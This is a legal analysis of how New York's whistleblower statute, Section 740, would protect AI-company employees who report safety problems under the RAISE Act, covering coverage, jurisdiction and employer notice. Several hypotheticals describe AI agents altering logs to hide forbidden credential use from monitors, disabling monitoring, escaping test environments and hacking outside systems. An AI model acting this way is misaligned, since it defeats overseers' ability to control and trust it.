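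The company would say that its model can hurt people only if a series of unlikely things happen. Someone would have to want a biological weapon, get past the model's safeguards, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the result. The legislature itself found only "concern" that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks". If such a possibility were specific enough, any employee at a frontier developer could claim protection for a general objection to the company's business, and the word "specific" would exclude very little.

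The employee can argue that Section 740's basic definition of a protected report should cover dangers that are further off, because it does not include the word "imminent". The legislature did use that word in the exception to the employer-notice rule, which applies where there is "an imminent and serious danger". Many ordinary safety hazards are also conditional. The blocked fire exit that Michael Spiegel reported at his hotel would hurt nobody until there was a fire, although the court revived his claim without deciding whether that danger was specific.

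Both arguments have force, but the company's is stronger against an employee who can say only that a catastrophe is possible. The employee has to explain how the harm could happen and why this model makes it more likely. A report might say that the model guided untrained people through a hazardous procedure in a trial, that a known way around its safeguards still works, and that the company plans to release the model on Thursday. Those facts would make the danger specific without a calculation of the odds of an attack. The biologist with the weak test has a harder case because a poor test leaves the danger unknown. A better experiment, or detailed results from a similar model, would help more than further criticism of the test.

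An unreleased model can pose a danger too. The RAISE Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing, storing and using a model, as well as deploying it. The agents that escaped from test environments show that keeping a system inside the company does not always keep it away from other people. But if an employee is concerned only about what customers might do with the model, a court will want to know when customers will get it. A company that hasn't decided whether to release the model could reasonably say that the employee's fear is premature because the company might still add safeguards.

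### Other laws an employee could cite

An employee can rely on any law the company appears to be breaking, including the many that apply to AI companies without mentioning AI. Court and agency orders also count, so a developer that ignored a court order to correct its safety practices would be committing a further violation.

California's SB 53 is the closest match to the RAISE Act. Davis Polk describes similar duties under both laws, with the same computing and revenue thresholds. However, a New York court may have to decide whether SB 53, as another state's law, counts as a "state" statute under Section 740.

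The text favors an employee who reports a violation of another state's law. It covers "any duly enacted federal, state or local statute", without limiting this to New York. The definition of a public body mentions "any state legislature", which would be an odd way to refer only to New York's. The list of what counts as a "law, rule or regulation" also may not be exhaustive, because the legislature introduced it with "includes" but used "means" to define "employee" and "employer". A company would reply that "state or local" in a New York statute ordinarily refers to New York and its towns and cities, and that New York has little reason to police compliance with California's laws. The employee probably has the better argument, but it would be risky to base a report on SB 53 alone.

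General Business Law Section 349 is a safer law to cite for a misleading claim to the public. It prohibits deceptive business practices, and the Attorney General can enforce it. The practice must be directed at consumers and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. A claim in a consumer chatbot's system card that the product had passed a safety evaluation could meet this test if the evaluation never took place. A claim in a technical appendix about biological weapons would be less likely to meet it, because few consumers choose a chatbot on that basis.

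Securities law prohibits materially false statements to investors, including investors in private companies. An employee who knows the company showed investors a false safety result could report it as possible securities fraud. A failed safety test is more likely to be material if it would delay the release of a major product than if the company could fix the problem in a week.

Reports about data security or hacking may also be protected. The Attorney General's September alert to AI workers mentions the SHIELD Act, which requires reasonable data security, and alleged violations of the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*. The SHIELD Act protects people's private information, so it would suit a report about poorly guarded customer conversations better than one about poorly guarded model weights. The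 federal law is aimed mainly at deliberate hacking, so a company whose agent unexpectedly broke into another firm's computers might not have violated it. The case against the company would look stronger if managers noticed the break-in and let the agent continue.

### Reports made before 1 January 2027

The RAISE Act has been enacted, but its duties do not start until 1 January 2027. Section 740 covers conduct that the employee reasonably believes "is in violation" of a law, and a company can't violate a duty that hasn't begun. An employee who cited only the RAISE Act in December 2026 would therefore have a weak case. The employee probably couldn't reasonably believe that the act had already taken effect, since the starting date has been public for months.

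Employees who don't want to wait for the RAISE Act can use the laws just described. SB 53 is the nearest substitute, though it may not count, and Section 349 and securities law have been in force for decades. The danger ground is also available now, so an employee who sees a real threat to the public has no legal reason to wait, and waiting could make the harm more likely.

Some conduct will begin before the RAISE Act takes effect and continue afterward. If a company releases a model on 20 December with a false system card, the Act does not require a transparency report for that release. It is arguable whether the company violates the ban on false statements by leaving the card on its website in January. The company would say it made the statement in December, while the employee would say it makes the statement to every new reader. If an executive repeats the false result in a January interview,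 the employee can report that new statement and avoid the argument.

A large developer must comply with its framework from 1 January, even for models released before that date, if the framework applies to them. If the developer promises in its framework to check a released model monthly and skips January's check, that would be a violation.

An employee who reported in December and still has the job could report again in January if the conduct continues. The second report could cite the RAISE Act, which would make it harder for the company to argue that no law applied. But the second report would do little to protect the employee from retaliation for the first, so the December report needs its own legal basis.

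### What would happen if Washington blocked the RAISE Act

As of early December 2026, the federal government had threatened the RAISE Act but not overridden it. President Trump's December 2025 executive order, as quoted by Davis Polk, directs federal officials to challenge "the most onerous and excessive" state AI laws. New York employees could still rely on the act during any such lawsuit unless a court suspended it.

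In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft bill described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A Senate draft would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

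The November midterm elections have made the outcome harder to predict. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the results won't end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that any bill would also have to survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation.

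A federal law of this kind would probably not displace Section 740, which is a general employment statute and doesn't target AI development. But it could affect which violations an employee could still report. A company would argue that it cannot violate a RAISE Act duty that federal law has displaced. The employee might answer that a ban on *enforcing* the act leaves it in place as a "duly enacted" state statute, but a court could easily decide that an unenforceable duty no longer binds the company. The employee could also argue that the act's ban on false statements covers what companies tell the public, and so falls outside a federal law about the development of models.

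If Congress replaced the RAISE Act with its own disclosure requirements, employees could keep much of their protection, because Section 740 also covers violations of federal statutes. A New York employee could report a breach of the federal requirements and sue under state law for any retaliation, unless Congress ruled that out. Employees would be much worse off if Congress overrode the RAISE Act without creating new duties. That would probably override SB 53 as well, leaving them with Section 740's protection for reporting dangers to public health or safety, and with general laws on fraud, consumer protection and data security.

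Timing would also matter. An employee who reported a RAISE Act violation before Congress acted could argue that their belief was reasonable at the time and that a later change in the law shouldn't make it unreasonable. A report made after a well-publicised override would be much harder to defend. A court ruling might have a narrower effect than an override by Congress, because the amending bill contains a severability clause. If a judge struck down the duty to publish a framework, for instance, the ban on false statements could survive.

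### Four reports to the Attorney General

The four employees below work in New York for large frontier developers and write to the Attorney General in the spring of 2027. Each has already told a supervisor about the concern and given the company time to respond.

In the first case, a tester reports that the company published an earlier model's biological-weapons result as the released model's. Section 740 probably protects this report, because the card appears to make a false statement about catastrophic risk. The card may also lack a required summary, because the act requires the results of assessments of "the frontier model" that the company is releasing, and nobody assessed that version.

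The main uncertainty is how much the later training changed the model. If it only shortened the model's answers, someone with the tester's expertise might not expect a different result, and the company could say the error was immaterial. If it improved the model's scientific reasoning, the old result is weak evidence about the new model. The report should explain why the later training could have affected the score and include any reason the company gave for treating the versions as equivalent.

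In the second case, a company promises in its framework that an outside laboratory "will evaluate every new frontier model for cyberattack capability before deployment". The laboratory is three weeks late, the company releases its new model without waiting, and a project manager reports this. This is the strongest of the four cases, because the act requires the company to comply with its framework and the commitment leaves little room for interpretation. If the company admitted in the system card that no outsider took part, the card would be truthful, but the company would still have broken its commitment.

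The company's best defense would be that the release was an update and not a "new" model, or that the company had already changed the framework. The project manager could be wrong on either point and still have a reasonable belief, unless they knew the facts that made the company right. The project manager's report would be much weaker if the framework had said that the company "aims to" use outside evaluators, because a single missed evaluation doesn't show that a company has abandoned an aim.

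The third employee is an engineer at a company that uses an AI agent to maintain its internal software. The engineer discovers that the agent has been altering activity logs to hide its use of forbidden credentials from the monitoring system. Managers confirm the finding and shut the agent down. Two weeks later, a colleague in the compliance department tells the engineer that the company has decided not to report the incident to the state.

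The agent deceived its developer to get around monitoring, and did so during ordinary work rather than in a test designed to provoke deception. The remaining question is whether its behavior "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". It probably does if the agent used the credentials to reach model weights or security controls, and Section 740 would then probably protect the engineer. It might not if the agent used them to finish a routine task sooner, so protection in that case is uncertain. Because alarming behavior alone isn't enough, the engineer has to say in the report why the behavior met the act's definition and that the company knew enough to start the 72-hour reporting period. Without the colleague's information, the engineer would also be guessing whether the company had filed a report.

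In the fourth case, a researcher reports that a new model is too dangerous to release. The researcher finds the published evaluations unconvincing and thinks any system this capable could escape human control. The company has followed its framework and described its tests accurately. Section 740 probably does not protect this report. The researcher has identified no violation, and a court would likely find the danger too general, even if the belief is sincere and many other experts share it.

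A jury might interpret "specific danger" more broadly, particularly if the researcher had deep expertise and the company's own staff were divided, but it would be unwise to risk a job on that. The researcher would have a much stronger case with evidence about this particular model, such as its repeated attempts to disable monitoring during trials, and evidence that the company planned to release it before fixing the problem. The report would then describe a company decision and how it could hurt people.

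## Who can rely on the statute, and does it matter where they work?

The four employees who wrote to the Attorney General all worked in New York for the company they reported. Many people who learn about safety problems at AI companies are in a different position. Some work for a staffing agency or an outside testing firm, some have already resigned, and most work in California. Section 740 probably protects a former employee who worked in Manhattan but not a current employee who works in San Francisco, even if both report the same false system card.

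### Who counts as an employee

Section 740, as published by the New York State Senate, defines an employee as someone who works "under the control and direction of an employer" for "wages or other remuneration". The definition includes former employees and individuals who work as independent contractors to further the employer's business, unless those contractors are employers themselves. A company needs only one employee to count as an employer.

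Researchers and engineers on the payroll clearly qualify, as do policy and communications staff. Those who draft a system card may be better placed than the people who test the model to judge whether the company acted in good faith, because they see the edits to the card.

Executives qualify if someone else directs their work. The plaintiff in *Webb-Weber* was a chief operating officer. In May 2026 a federal court refused to dismiss a whistleblower claim by an engineering executive at Chartwell Pharmaceuticals who had reported unsafe manufacturing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026). A head of safety who answers to a chief executive should meet the definition. A founder who controls the board might not, and an outside director might not either, because a director's job is to oversee the company.

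Whether Section 740 covers contractors depends partly on how they do business. It covers a freelance red-teamer whom a developer hires for three weeks to attack a model and find its weaknesses. It probably doesn't cover a red-teamer who employs an assistant, even if the assistant never worked on the project. Coverage is also uncertain for contractors who bill through their own company, because the definition covers only "natural persons" and the developer could argue that it hired the company.

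Unpaid advisers, such as an academic who sits on a safety advisory board, have the weakest claim because they receive no wages or other remuneration. Stock options would probably count as remuneration, but an adviser who attends four meetings a year would still struggle to show that the company directed their work. An unpaid adviser could claim to be a contractor instead, since the contractor part of the definition doesn't mention pay, but its phrase "employed as" suggests a paid engagement.

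An agency worker may have two employers. Suppose an agency pays a data specialist who sits in the developer's office and takes daily instructions from its managers. The definition doesn't expressly require the wages to come from the company that gives the instructions. In other employment disputes, New York courts treat two companies as joint employers if both have enough control over matters such as hiring, discipline and supervision. That approach would let the specialist sue the developer for removing them from a project after they reported a safety concern, but no leading decision applies it to Section 740.

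The statute may not protect an employee who is punished for someone else's report. For example, a lab might fire an engineer because the engineer's partner wrote to the Attorney General. In *Batayneh v. Reunited Clothing, LLC* (2025), in New York's trial court, the defendants argued that Section 740 doesn't protect people close to a whistleblower. The text supports their argument, since it bars retaliation against an employee "because such employee" made a report.

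### People who have resigned

A researcher who writes to the Attorney General after resigning can still have a claim. Section 740 also forbids actions that would harm a former employee's current or future employment, such as falsely warning a new employer about them.

Researchers often move between AI companies, and the statute has a gap for those who do. Suppose a rival hires a researcher, learns that they reported a safety concern about their old company, and fires them for fear that they will do it again. Section 740 protects reports about a practice "of the employer", and the researcher has reported nothing about the rival. The old company could be liable if it encouraged the firing, but otherwise the researcher probably has no claim under Section 740 against either company.

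### Staff of outside testing firms

Outside evaluators may know as much about a failed safety test as anyone at the developer. The RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose the role of outside evaluators but does not protect the evaluators' staff, and Section 740 is poorly suited to their situation.

Suppose a testing firm in Brooklyn evaluates a model for a developer. A biologist at the firm notices that the system card credits the firm with testing the released version, though the firm tested only an earlier one. The biologist reports this to the Attorney General. The developer complains to the firm, which fires the biologist to keep its biggest client.

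The firm employs the biologist, but the report was about the developer. If the biologist sues the developer instead, the developer will reply that it never employed the biologist.

A recent decision suggests that judges will take the words "of the employer" seriously. David Kovacs worked for AudioEye, a web accessibility company. He alleged that its chief executive had pressed him to post fake reviews of a video game made by a separate company that the chief executive had co-founded, and had proposed a scheme to manipulate AudioEye's shares. In *Kovacs v AudioEye, Inc* (2025), Justice Anar Rathod Patel of the New York Supreme Court dismissed his Section 740 claim. She cited *Komorek v. Conflict International*, a federal case that failed because the plaintiffs hadn't identified illegal practices that the defendant "itself engaged in".

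Kovacs's claim had other defects. He identified no trades made under the alleged scheme, and he had told the chairman only that the chief executive wanted him to do "unethical" things. The case therefore doesn't decide what happens when an employee makes a clear report about another company, but a testing firm would certainly cite it.

The biologist's best option is to report what the testing firm itself did. Hamdan Azhar's complaint involved an outside contractor, but it survived because, as the New York Supreme Court described it, he was objecting to BlackRock's own handling of the contract. If the testing firm's managers approved the false sentence in the system card, the biologist could reasonably believe that the firm had helped deceive the public. If the developer misquoted the firm without its knowledge, the biologist may have no wrongdoing by the firm to report.

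The biologist would have had more legal protection as a freelancer. A developer that hires an individual expert directly is that expert's employer under Section 740, so the expert can report the developer and sue it if it cancels the contract in retaliation. An expert who runs the same test as an employee of a testing firm probably can't sue the developer. There might be an exception for someone who works in the developer's office under its managers, because they could make the same joint employer argument as an agency worker.

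Staff and volunteers at non-profit evaluators may have another option under Section 715-b of New York's Not-for-Profit Corporation Law, which requires larger non-profits to adopt a policy against retaliation. In *Rosen v Zionist Organization of America* (2024), the Appellate Division's First Department revived a claim under that section. But the section too concerns wrongdoing by or within the non-profit, so it wouldn't help the biologist if only the developer was at fault.

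### Parent companies and subsidiaries

AI developers often belong to larger corporate groups. If a cloud engineer employed by a parent company reports a practice at its AI subsidiary, the parent could argue that the practice is the subsidiary's, not its own.

Judge Liman didn't have to resolve that issue in *Accettola v. He* (2025), the case about pandemic relief loans, because he rejected Hong Danielle Accettola's claim on other grounds, including a lack of proof that her complaints led to her firing. Accettola was president of WL Global, which paid her, but her main complaints about the loans concerned WeEducation, another company with the same owner. She testified that WL Global had followed the law "100 percent".

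A Delaware case is more encouraging. Joseph Pickering assessed risks for the telehealth company Teladoc, including at its online therapy subsidiary, BetterHelp. He said BetterHelp's president had told him to rewrite an assessment to make it more positive, and that he believed federal regulators required the assessment. He complained to Teladoc's ethics hotline. An outside investigation didn't substantiate the complaint, and Teladoc laid him off within minutes of sending him the result.

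In *Pickering v. Teladoc Health Inc* (2025), Teladoc argued that it wasn't responsible for the conduct of its subsidiary, BetterHelp. Magistrate Judge Sherry Fallon of the federal court in Delaware found enough of a connection for the claim to continue. Teladoc had assigned Pickering the work, and BetterHelp's president sat on Teladoc's executive team.

At that point, Fallon was applying Delaware's whistleblower law, which covers wrongdoing by an employer "or an agent thereof". Section 740 doesn't use those words when it describes a protected report. An engineer in New York could still use similar facts to argue that the parent took part in the subsidiary's conduct.

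### Working outside New York

Section 740 doesn't state where an employee must work, and it isn't limited to New York companies, so an AI developer based in San Francisco can be an employer under it. But New York courts generally presume that a state statute doesn't apply outside the state unless the legislature clearly provided otherwise.

The First Department took this approach to the Labor Law's wage rules in *Rodriguez v KGA Inc* (2017), rejecting claims for work done exclusively outside the state. A whistleblower could try to distinguish that case by pointing out that the minimum wage article includes a policy statement about people employed "in the state of New York" and Section 740 contains nothing similar.

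A later retaliation decision poses a harder problem for employees who work outside New York. Michael Lee worked for IBM from his home in Texas. He reported to managers in New York, served mostly New York clients and visited the state two or three times a year for two or three days at a time. He sued under Labor Law Section 215, which protects employees who complain about violations of the Labor Law. In *Kingston v. International Business Machines Corporation* (FindLaw), the First Department rejected that claim in 2020 because he had done almost all his work outside New York.

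Section 215 is a separate provision, but like Section 740 it bars retaliation for complaints, and a judge in Manhattan would probably apply the same territorial limit to Section 740. A tester in San Francisco is in much the same position as Lee. It would probably make no difference that executives in New York decided to fire the tester, or that the report went to New York's Attorney General.

*Pickering* is more favorable to employees and directly concerns Section 740. Pickering worked mainly from home in Delaware, but in an earlier role he had spent about a week each quarter in New York. Teladoc later brought him to Purchase, New York, for a three-day strategy session and again for an interview about his ethics complaint. Fallon applied a test from a 2013 wage case, *O'Neill v. Mermaid Touring*, which treated "where the employee is laboring" as the "crucial issue". She found that Pickering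 had plausibly alleged that he worked in New York, and recommended letting his Section 740 claim continue.

Her ruling is difficult to reconcile with Lee's case, since both men made short trips to New York. It was also only a recommendation to a district judge, and New York courts don't have to follow a federal court in Delaware on what a New York statute means. The interview is the best reason to treat Pickering differently from Lee, because Teladoc summoned him to New York about the complaint he says he lost his job over. A Californian whose company did the same could make this argument, but flying in for an occasional team meeting would help much less.

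Having a home in New York isn't enough under the *O'Neill* test. The plaintiff in that case had her main home in New York but lost her claim to overtime for work she did elsewhere.

### The impact test in discrimination cases

New York's human rights laws, which ban discrimination, use a different test. In *Hoffman v. Parade Publications* (2010), the Court of Appeals required non-residents to show that the discrimination had an impact within New York. Hoffman lived and worked in Georgia. His employer had decided in New York City to dismiss him, but the court held that making the decision there wasn't enough.

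The spread of remote work hasn't changed the test. Workforce Bulletin's *New York's Anti-Discrimination Laws Do Not Protect Out-of-State Remote Workers* describes *Shiber v. Centerview Partners*, in which Judge Edgardo Ramos held that where an employee felt the impact still mattered, even if the employer was in New York.

The Court of Appeals widened the test in *Syeed v. Bloomberg* (2024), holding that the laws also protect non-residents who "proactively sought an actual city- or state-based job opportunity", according to Pospis Law's *NY Court of Appeals Issues Worker-Friendly Decision* (2024). Losing the chance at a New York job counts as an impact in New York, even for someone who has never worked there.

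If courts applied the impact test to Section 740, most Californians would still lose, for the same reason Hoffman did. *Syeed* might help a tester in San Francisco whose company cancelled a planned transfer to New York because the tester had reported a safety concern. Under the *O'Neill* test, that tester would probably have no claim.

However, the analogy may not hold. Alexi's *Does New York employment law apply to an employee who*, a memo from a legal research company, cites *Magnuson v. Newman* for the view that *Hoffman* applies only to the human rights laws. Those laws also protect job applicants, whereas Section 740 protects people who work or used to work for the employer. The employee's place of work is therefore the safer guide.

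### Home workers, commuters and transfers

A researcher who works from home in Queens for a San Francisco company should meet the place-of-work test, even if the company has no New York office. The human rights laws also cover an out-of-state employer whose conduct affects employment in New York, according to an Appellate Division opinion on FindLaw.

The researcher may also be able to sue out-of-state managers in New York. AudioEye's chairman lived in Texas, but Justice Patel held that her court had jurisdiction over him because he regularly called and emailed Kovacs about work and knew that Kovacs lived in New York. Kovacs's claim still failed. The dispute also spread to Florida, where AudioEye and its chief executive sued Kovacs five days after he filed his New York case.

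It is harder to tell which state's law covers an engineer who is assigned to a Manhattan office but usually works from home in New Jersey. The Zionist Organization of America hired John Rosen for its New York office in 2017, and he began working from his New Jersey home in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The First Department held that he hadn't alleged that he worked in New Jersey, as that state's whistleblower law required, according to Pospis Law's *NY Appellate Division, First Department Affirms Dismissal of NJLAD Claim* (2024).

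The engineer could argue that someone in Rosen's position must still count as working in New York, because otherwise no state would protect them. The company could answer that Rosen was at home because of an emergency, while an engineer who chose to work from home permanently is working in New Jersey. That answer becomes weaker the more days the engineer spends in Manhattan. A contract that names Manhattan as the workplace would also help the engineer.

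A company might also respond to a report by moving the employee out of New York. Jun Liu's employer, a Hong Kong company, had seconded him to its New York office. He said it transferred him to Hong Kong because he had complained about kickbacks. The company fired him after he returned to New York, worked mainly from his home there and refused orders to report to the Hong Kong office.

In *Jun Liu v China Orient Advisors Inc* (2024), Justice Louis Nock dismissed Liu's Section 740 claims without discussing whether the statute applied to someone whose post was in Hong Kong. He held that Liu had sued too late over the transfer, under the one-year limit that then applied, and that disobeying the orders was a ground for firing him under his contract. Liu had sued just under two years after the transfer, so he would have met the current deadline. If an AI company orders a tester to move to California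 after the tester reports a safety concern, it could likewise cite a refusal as a ground for firing, so the tester might do better to challenge the transfer itself.

### Venue and choice-of-law clauses

Section 740 lets an employee sue in the county where the retaliation occurred, where the employee lives or where the employer has its principal place of business. This clause only determines which county can hear a valid claim, so it doesn't give a Californian the right to sue a company just because its headquarters are in Manhattan. Nor does the choice of counties show that the legislature meant to protect people who work in other states, because the three options make sense for someone who lives in Westchester and loses a job in Brooklyn at a company based in Manhattan.

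A contract that chooses another state's law can also complicate a claim. If a tester in Manhattan has signed an employment agreement under which California law governs "this agreement", the company might argue that the tester has given up the protection of Section 740. That argument would probably fail, because New York courts usually read such wording to cover only disputes about the contract, and a retaliation claim comes from a statute. The company would have a stronger argument if the clause covered every dispute arising from the employment. The tester would then have to argue that New York's policy of protecting whistleblowers overrides the company's choice of law.

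A New York choice-of-law clause probably wouldn't extend Section 740 to a tester who works in San Francisco. The parties would have chosen New York law with its limits, and one of those appears to be that the employee must work in New York. Contract terms have mattered in federal cases, though. In May 2025 a federal court in Washington, D.C., dismissed a Sarbanes-Oxley claim after considering that the employee worked abroad and that US law didn't govern the employment contract, according to Proskauer's *DC District Court Dismisses SOX Whistleblower Retaliation Claim* (2025).

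Even without a choice-of-law clause, a company can ask a court to apply another state's law. Teladoc argued that Delaware had the closest relationship to Pickering's case, so only Delaware's whistleblower law should apply. Fallon rejected this because Teladoc hadn't shown that the two states' laws conflicted. A company that explained the differences properly might do better. If the contract requires arbitration, an arbitrator might decide these issues instead of a judge.

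### Where the model is and where the worker is

The RAISE Act may cover a model even if Section 740 does not cover the person who reports a problem with it. Because the act covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, it almost certainly covers a chatbot that New Yorkers can use, even if the company built it entirely in California. A tester in San Francisco may therefore discover a violation of New York law, and the New York Attorney General can act on the tester's report. But if the company retaliates, the tester will probably have to rely on California's protections.

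Conversely, suppose a tester works in Manhattan on a model that the company trains in Texas and uses only internally. Section 740 covers the tester, but the company might deny that the RAISE Act covers the model. The tester could reply that testing is part of development, so the company is developing the model partly in New York. If that argument failed, the tester would need to rely on another law or on a danger to the public.

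Under the text the New York State Senate publishes, a developer doesn't "deploy" a model by giving a third party access mainly to evaluate it. Sending an unreleased model to the testing firm in Brooklyn would therefore not be deployment in New York. The model might still be "operating" in New York while the firm runs its tests, although the company could point out that the servers are elsewhere.

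### Which developers have New York offices

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based in California and also have offices in New York City. The size of an office is a poor guide to how many potential whistleblowers work there, because most of its staff may work in sales or advertising and never see a safety test.

The state will soon have an official list of these offices. Each large frontier developer must give the DFS office the address of every office it maintains in New York in its disclosure statement. The act doesn't require headcounts, but the DFS office could ask for them because it decides what else the form must include.

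## Must the employee tell the company first, and who may receive the report?

An employee who writes to the Attorney General without first telling a supervisor and giving the company time to act loses Section 740's protection for that report, unless one of five exceptions applies. The employee commits no offence by making the report, and the Attorney General can still use it.

### Permitted recipients

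Section 740 protects disclosures to supervisors and to public bodies. In the text that the New York State Senate publishes, "public body" includes:

- Congress, any state legislature and elected local bodies, along with their members and employees;
- federal, state and local courts, their members and employees, and juries;
- federal, state and local agencies and authorities;
- law enforcement agencies, prosecutors' offices and police officers;
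- federal, state and local executive departments;
- any division, board, bureau, office, committee or commission of these bodies.

The Attorney General's office enforces state law and prosecutes some crimes, and the Attorney General heads the state's Department of Law, so the office fits at least three of these descriptions. Its new AI unit, ASSET, qualifies because it is part of the office. The DFS office qualifies because it belongs to an executive department that is also a regulator. An aide to a state senator qualifies too. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, probably doesn't qualify, because it is not a federal, state or local body.

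The DFS office will have its own reporting channel, but only for critical safety incidents. *Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026), the section of the RAISE Act that creates the channel, requires a report to give the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can file reports, and the section does not exclude a developer's own staff. An employee's complaint about a false system card would instead go to the Attorney General, who can sue over it.

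### Journalists, social media and outside groups

Section 740 does not protect an employee who takes a concern to a newspaper, posts it online, or sends it to a campaign group or an independent researcher. A court would be unlikely to count a newspaper as a public body, because everything listed in the definition is part of government. The employee could still argue that the list is incomplete, since the definition begins with "includes".

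Section 741, the neighbouring statute for health care workers, makes it even less likely that Section 740 protects disclosures to the media or the public. As reprinted in a 2025 New York State Assembly bill, A. 7743, Section 741 expressly protects some disclosures to "a news media outlet" or a public social media forum. The legislature amended both sections in 2021 but did not copy those words into Section 740. A. 7743 would have protected disclosures "to the public", but the current text of Section 740 does not include that change.

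An employee who instead calls a newspaper interview an objection has a weak argument. Section 740 protects anyone who "objects to" a practice and does not specify who must hear the objection, but counting interviews as objections would make its list of permitted recipients almost pointless.

An employee who talks to a reporter is still protected for a separate report to the Attorney General. But if the company fires the employee, it can say the interview was the reason.

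### What the employer-notice rule applies to

The rule about telling the company first applies only to disclosures to a public body under paragraph (a) of Section 740's list of protected acts. Telling a supervisor is also protected, so a company that fires a tester for warning a supervisor can be liable even if the tester never contacts a public body.

Paragraph (b) protects employees who give information to a public body "conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry", and the notice rule does not mention that paragraph. If the Attorney General is already investigating a system card and calls the tester, the tester can answer without telling a supervisor first. The office's general invitation to AI workers probably isn't an inquiry into any particular company's practice, so an employee who responds to it still needs to give notice. An investigation that began with the employee's own report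 would not excuse a failure to give notice before that report.

Paragraph (c) covers objecting to a practice or refusing to take part in it, and the notice rule doesn't mention that paragraph either. So a tester can decline to approve a false system card without first giving the company time to correct it.

An outside report can overlap with an objection, as in *Villarin v Rabbi Haskel Lookstein School* (2012). Joyce Villarin, a school nurse, told the head of her school's lower division that she had to report a father who admitted hitting his son. By her account, the head discouraged her. She reported the father to the state's child abuse register the next day, and the school later dismissed her. The court let her claim proceed by a vote of three to two. Justice Renwick's majority opinion quoted paragraph (c) as the applicable provision and did not discuss the notice rule.

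An AI employee could cite *Villarin* to argue that reporting to the state amounts to refusing to take part in a cover-up. But child protection law required the nurse in that case to report, while the RAISE Act does not require individual testers to do so. Also, if every outside report counted as a refusal, the notice rule would have no effect. An employee would be safer giving the company notice first.

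### A good-faith effort

The best guide to the words "good faith effort" is a Court of Appeals decision about similar wording in Civil Service Law Section 75-b, which covers public employees.

John Tipaldo, a New York City transportation official, suspected that his department's two most senior officials had given a contract for street signs to an acquaintance of one of them. He told his immediate supervisors and, one or two business days later, the department's inspector general. The law required him to try to tell the "appointing authority", which in his case meant the two officials he suspected. Judge Abdus-Salaam, writing for the court in *Tipaldo v Lynn* (2015), held that his "overall actions" showed good faith. She explained that notice was meant to let the employer stop the violation, and that strict compliance would not have served that purpose.

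The case for applying *Tipaldo* to Section 740 is good. The legislature added the same phrase to Section 740 six years later, and the Appellate Division, First Department found in *Spiegel* that the 2022 amendments were meant to remove a discrepancy between the two laws. A company could answer that Section 75-b excused notice only for an imminent danger, so the court had to read "good faith" broadly to help Tipaldo. Section 740 has four more exceptions, so courts may have less need to read the phrase that broadly. City rules also required Tipaldo to go to the inspector general without delay, which helped explain his haste.

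The employee has to describe the "activity, policy or practice", but Section 740 doesn't require them to name a law or say they plan to contact the state. In *Knighton v Municipal Credit Union* (2009), Dolores Knighton, a credit analyst, complained repeatedly to her supervisor about two co-workers. After one of them charged at her with a raised fist, she complained to the supervisor again and to a human resources executive, and then called the federal workplace safety agency. The supervisor had done nothing except encourage her to complain less and be more of a "team player". Justice York found her internal complaints sufficient even under the stricter rule that then applied.

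### Who counts as a supervisor

A supervisor is someone "within an employer's organization" who either directs the employee's work or has "managerial authority to take corrective action" on the violation. The tester's line manager therefore qualifies even without any say over releases, as does a head of safety in another department who can delay a release.

A message to a safety team is less certain to count as notice to a supervisor, because a team of researchers who can only advise may not include one. A post in a chat channel with 200 members might never reach a supervisor. The tester can remove the doubt by addressing the same message to their manager by name.

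An ethics hotline raises a similar problem, especially if an outside contractor answers it, because the contractor's staff are not within the employer's organization. The report would count once the contractor passed it to a manager with power to act. If it never reached such a manager, the employee could still argue that using the company's official channel was a good-faith effort. That argument should usually succeed, since a company that directs its staff to a hotline would struggle to object that they used it.

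Some advice to employers makes this problem more likely. In SHRM's *New York Significantly Expands Whistleblower Law*, an article for human resources managers, the lawyer David Baron recommends sending internal reports to someone with no control over the whistleblower's employment. That protects the employee but rules out the line manager, so the recipient would need managerial authority over the violation itself, which a junior compliance officer may not have.

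An anonymous channel can also satisfy the rule, because Section 740 requires the employee to bring the practice to a supervisor's attention but doesn't require a signature. However, no New York decision appears to settle whether an ethics hotline or an anonymous channel is enough under the 2022 text. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel in California, and a company may open it to its New York staff too. The employee may later have to prove who sent the message, and a case number or a copy of the message can help.

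The rule also applies to people who have resigned, even though they no longer have a supervisor. If they did not notify the company of the problem before leaving, they should write to a manager who could still correct it.

### A reasonable opportunity to correct

Section 740 doesn't specify how many days an employee must give the company to correct the problem. A reasonable period probably depends on how long the correction would take and how soon the harm could occur. A company can correct a false sentence in a system card in an afternoon, but repeating a biological-weapons test with human participants could take weeks. Tipaldo is a useful precedent for giving only one or two business days, but relying on it would not be safe in every case.

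Whether the employee has given the company a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem also depends on how the company responds. If a manager promises a new test by Tuesday, an employee who goes to the state on Monday has probably not given the company that opportunity. If the manager refuses to do anything, waiting longer serves little purpose.

An employee keeps the right to report a problem after the company corrects it. Section 740 requires that the company have an opportunity to correct the problem, but doesn't make protection depend on the company failing to do so. A tester could therefore still tell the Attorney General about a false card that the company has since fixed, because the company may have violated the RAISE Act while the card was online.

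### The five exceptions

The employee does not have to notify the company when "there is an imminent and serious danger to the public health or safety". This wording doesn't mention the employee's belief, so a company could argue that the danger must have been real. Law firms' summaries of this exception can mislead. Nixon Peabody describes it as depending on what the employee reasonably believes, and Fisher Phillips writes "imminent or serious", which would excuse employees from giving notice far more often.

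A release that is days away doesn't necessarily create an imminent danger. If the concern is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, that person might still need months of laboratory work. The exception fits a model that can break into hospital networks by itself, because an attack could follow within hours of release. It fits even better if an agent has already escaped a test environment and is attacking outside systems.

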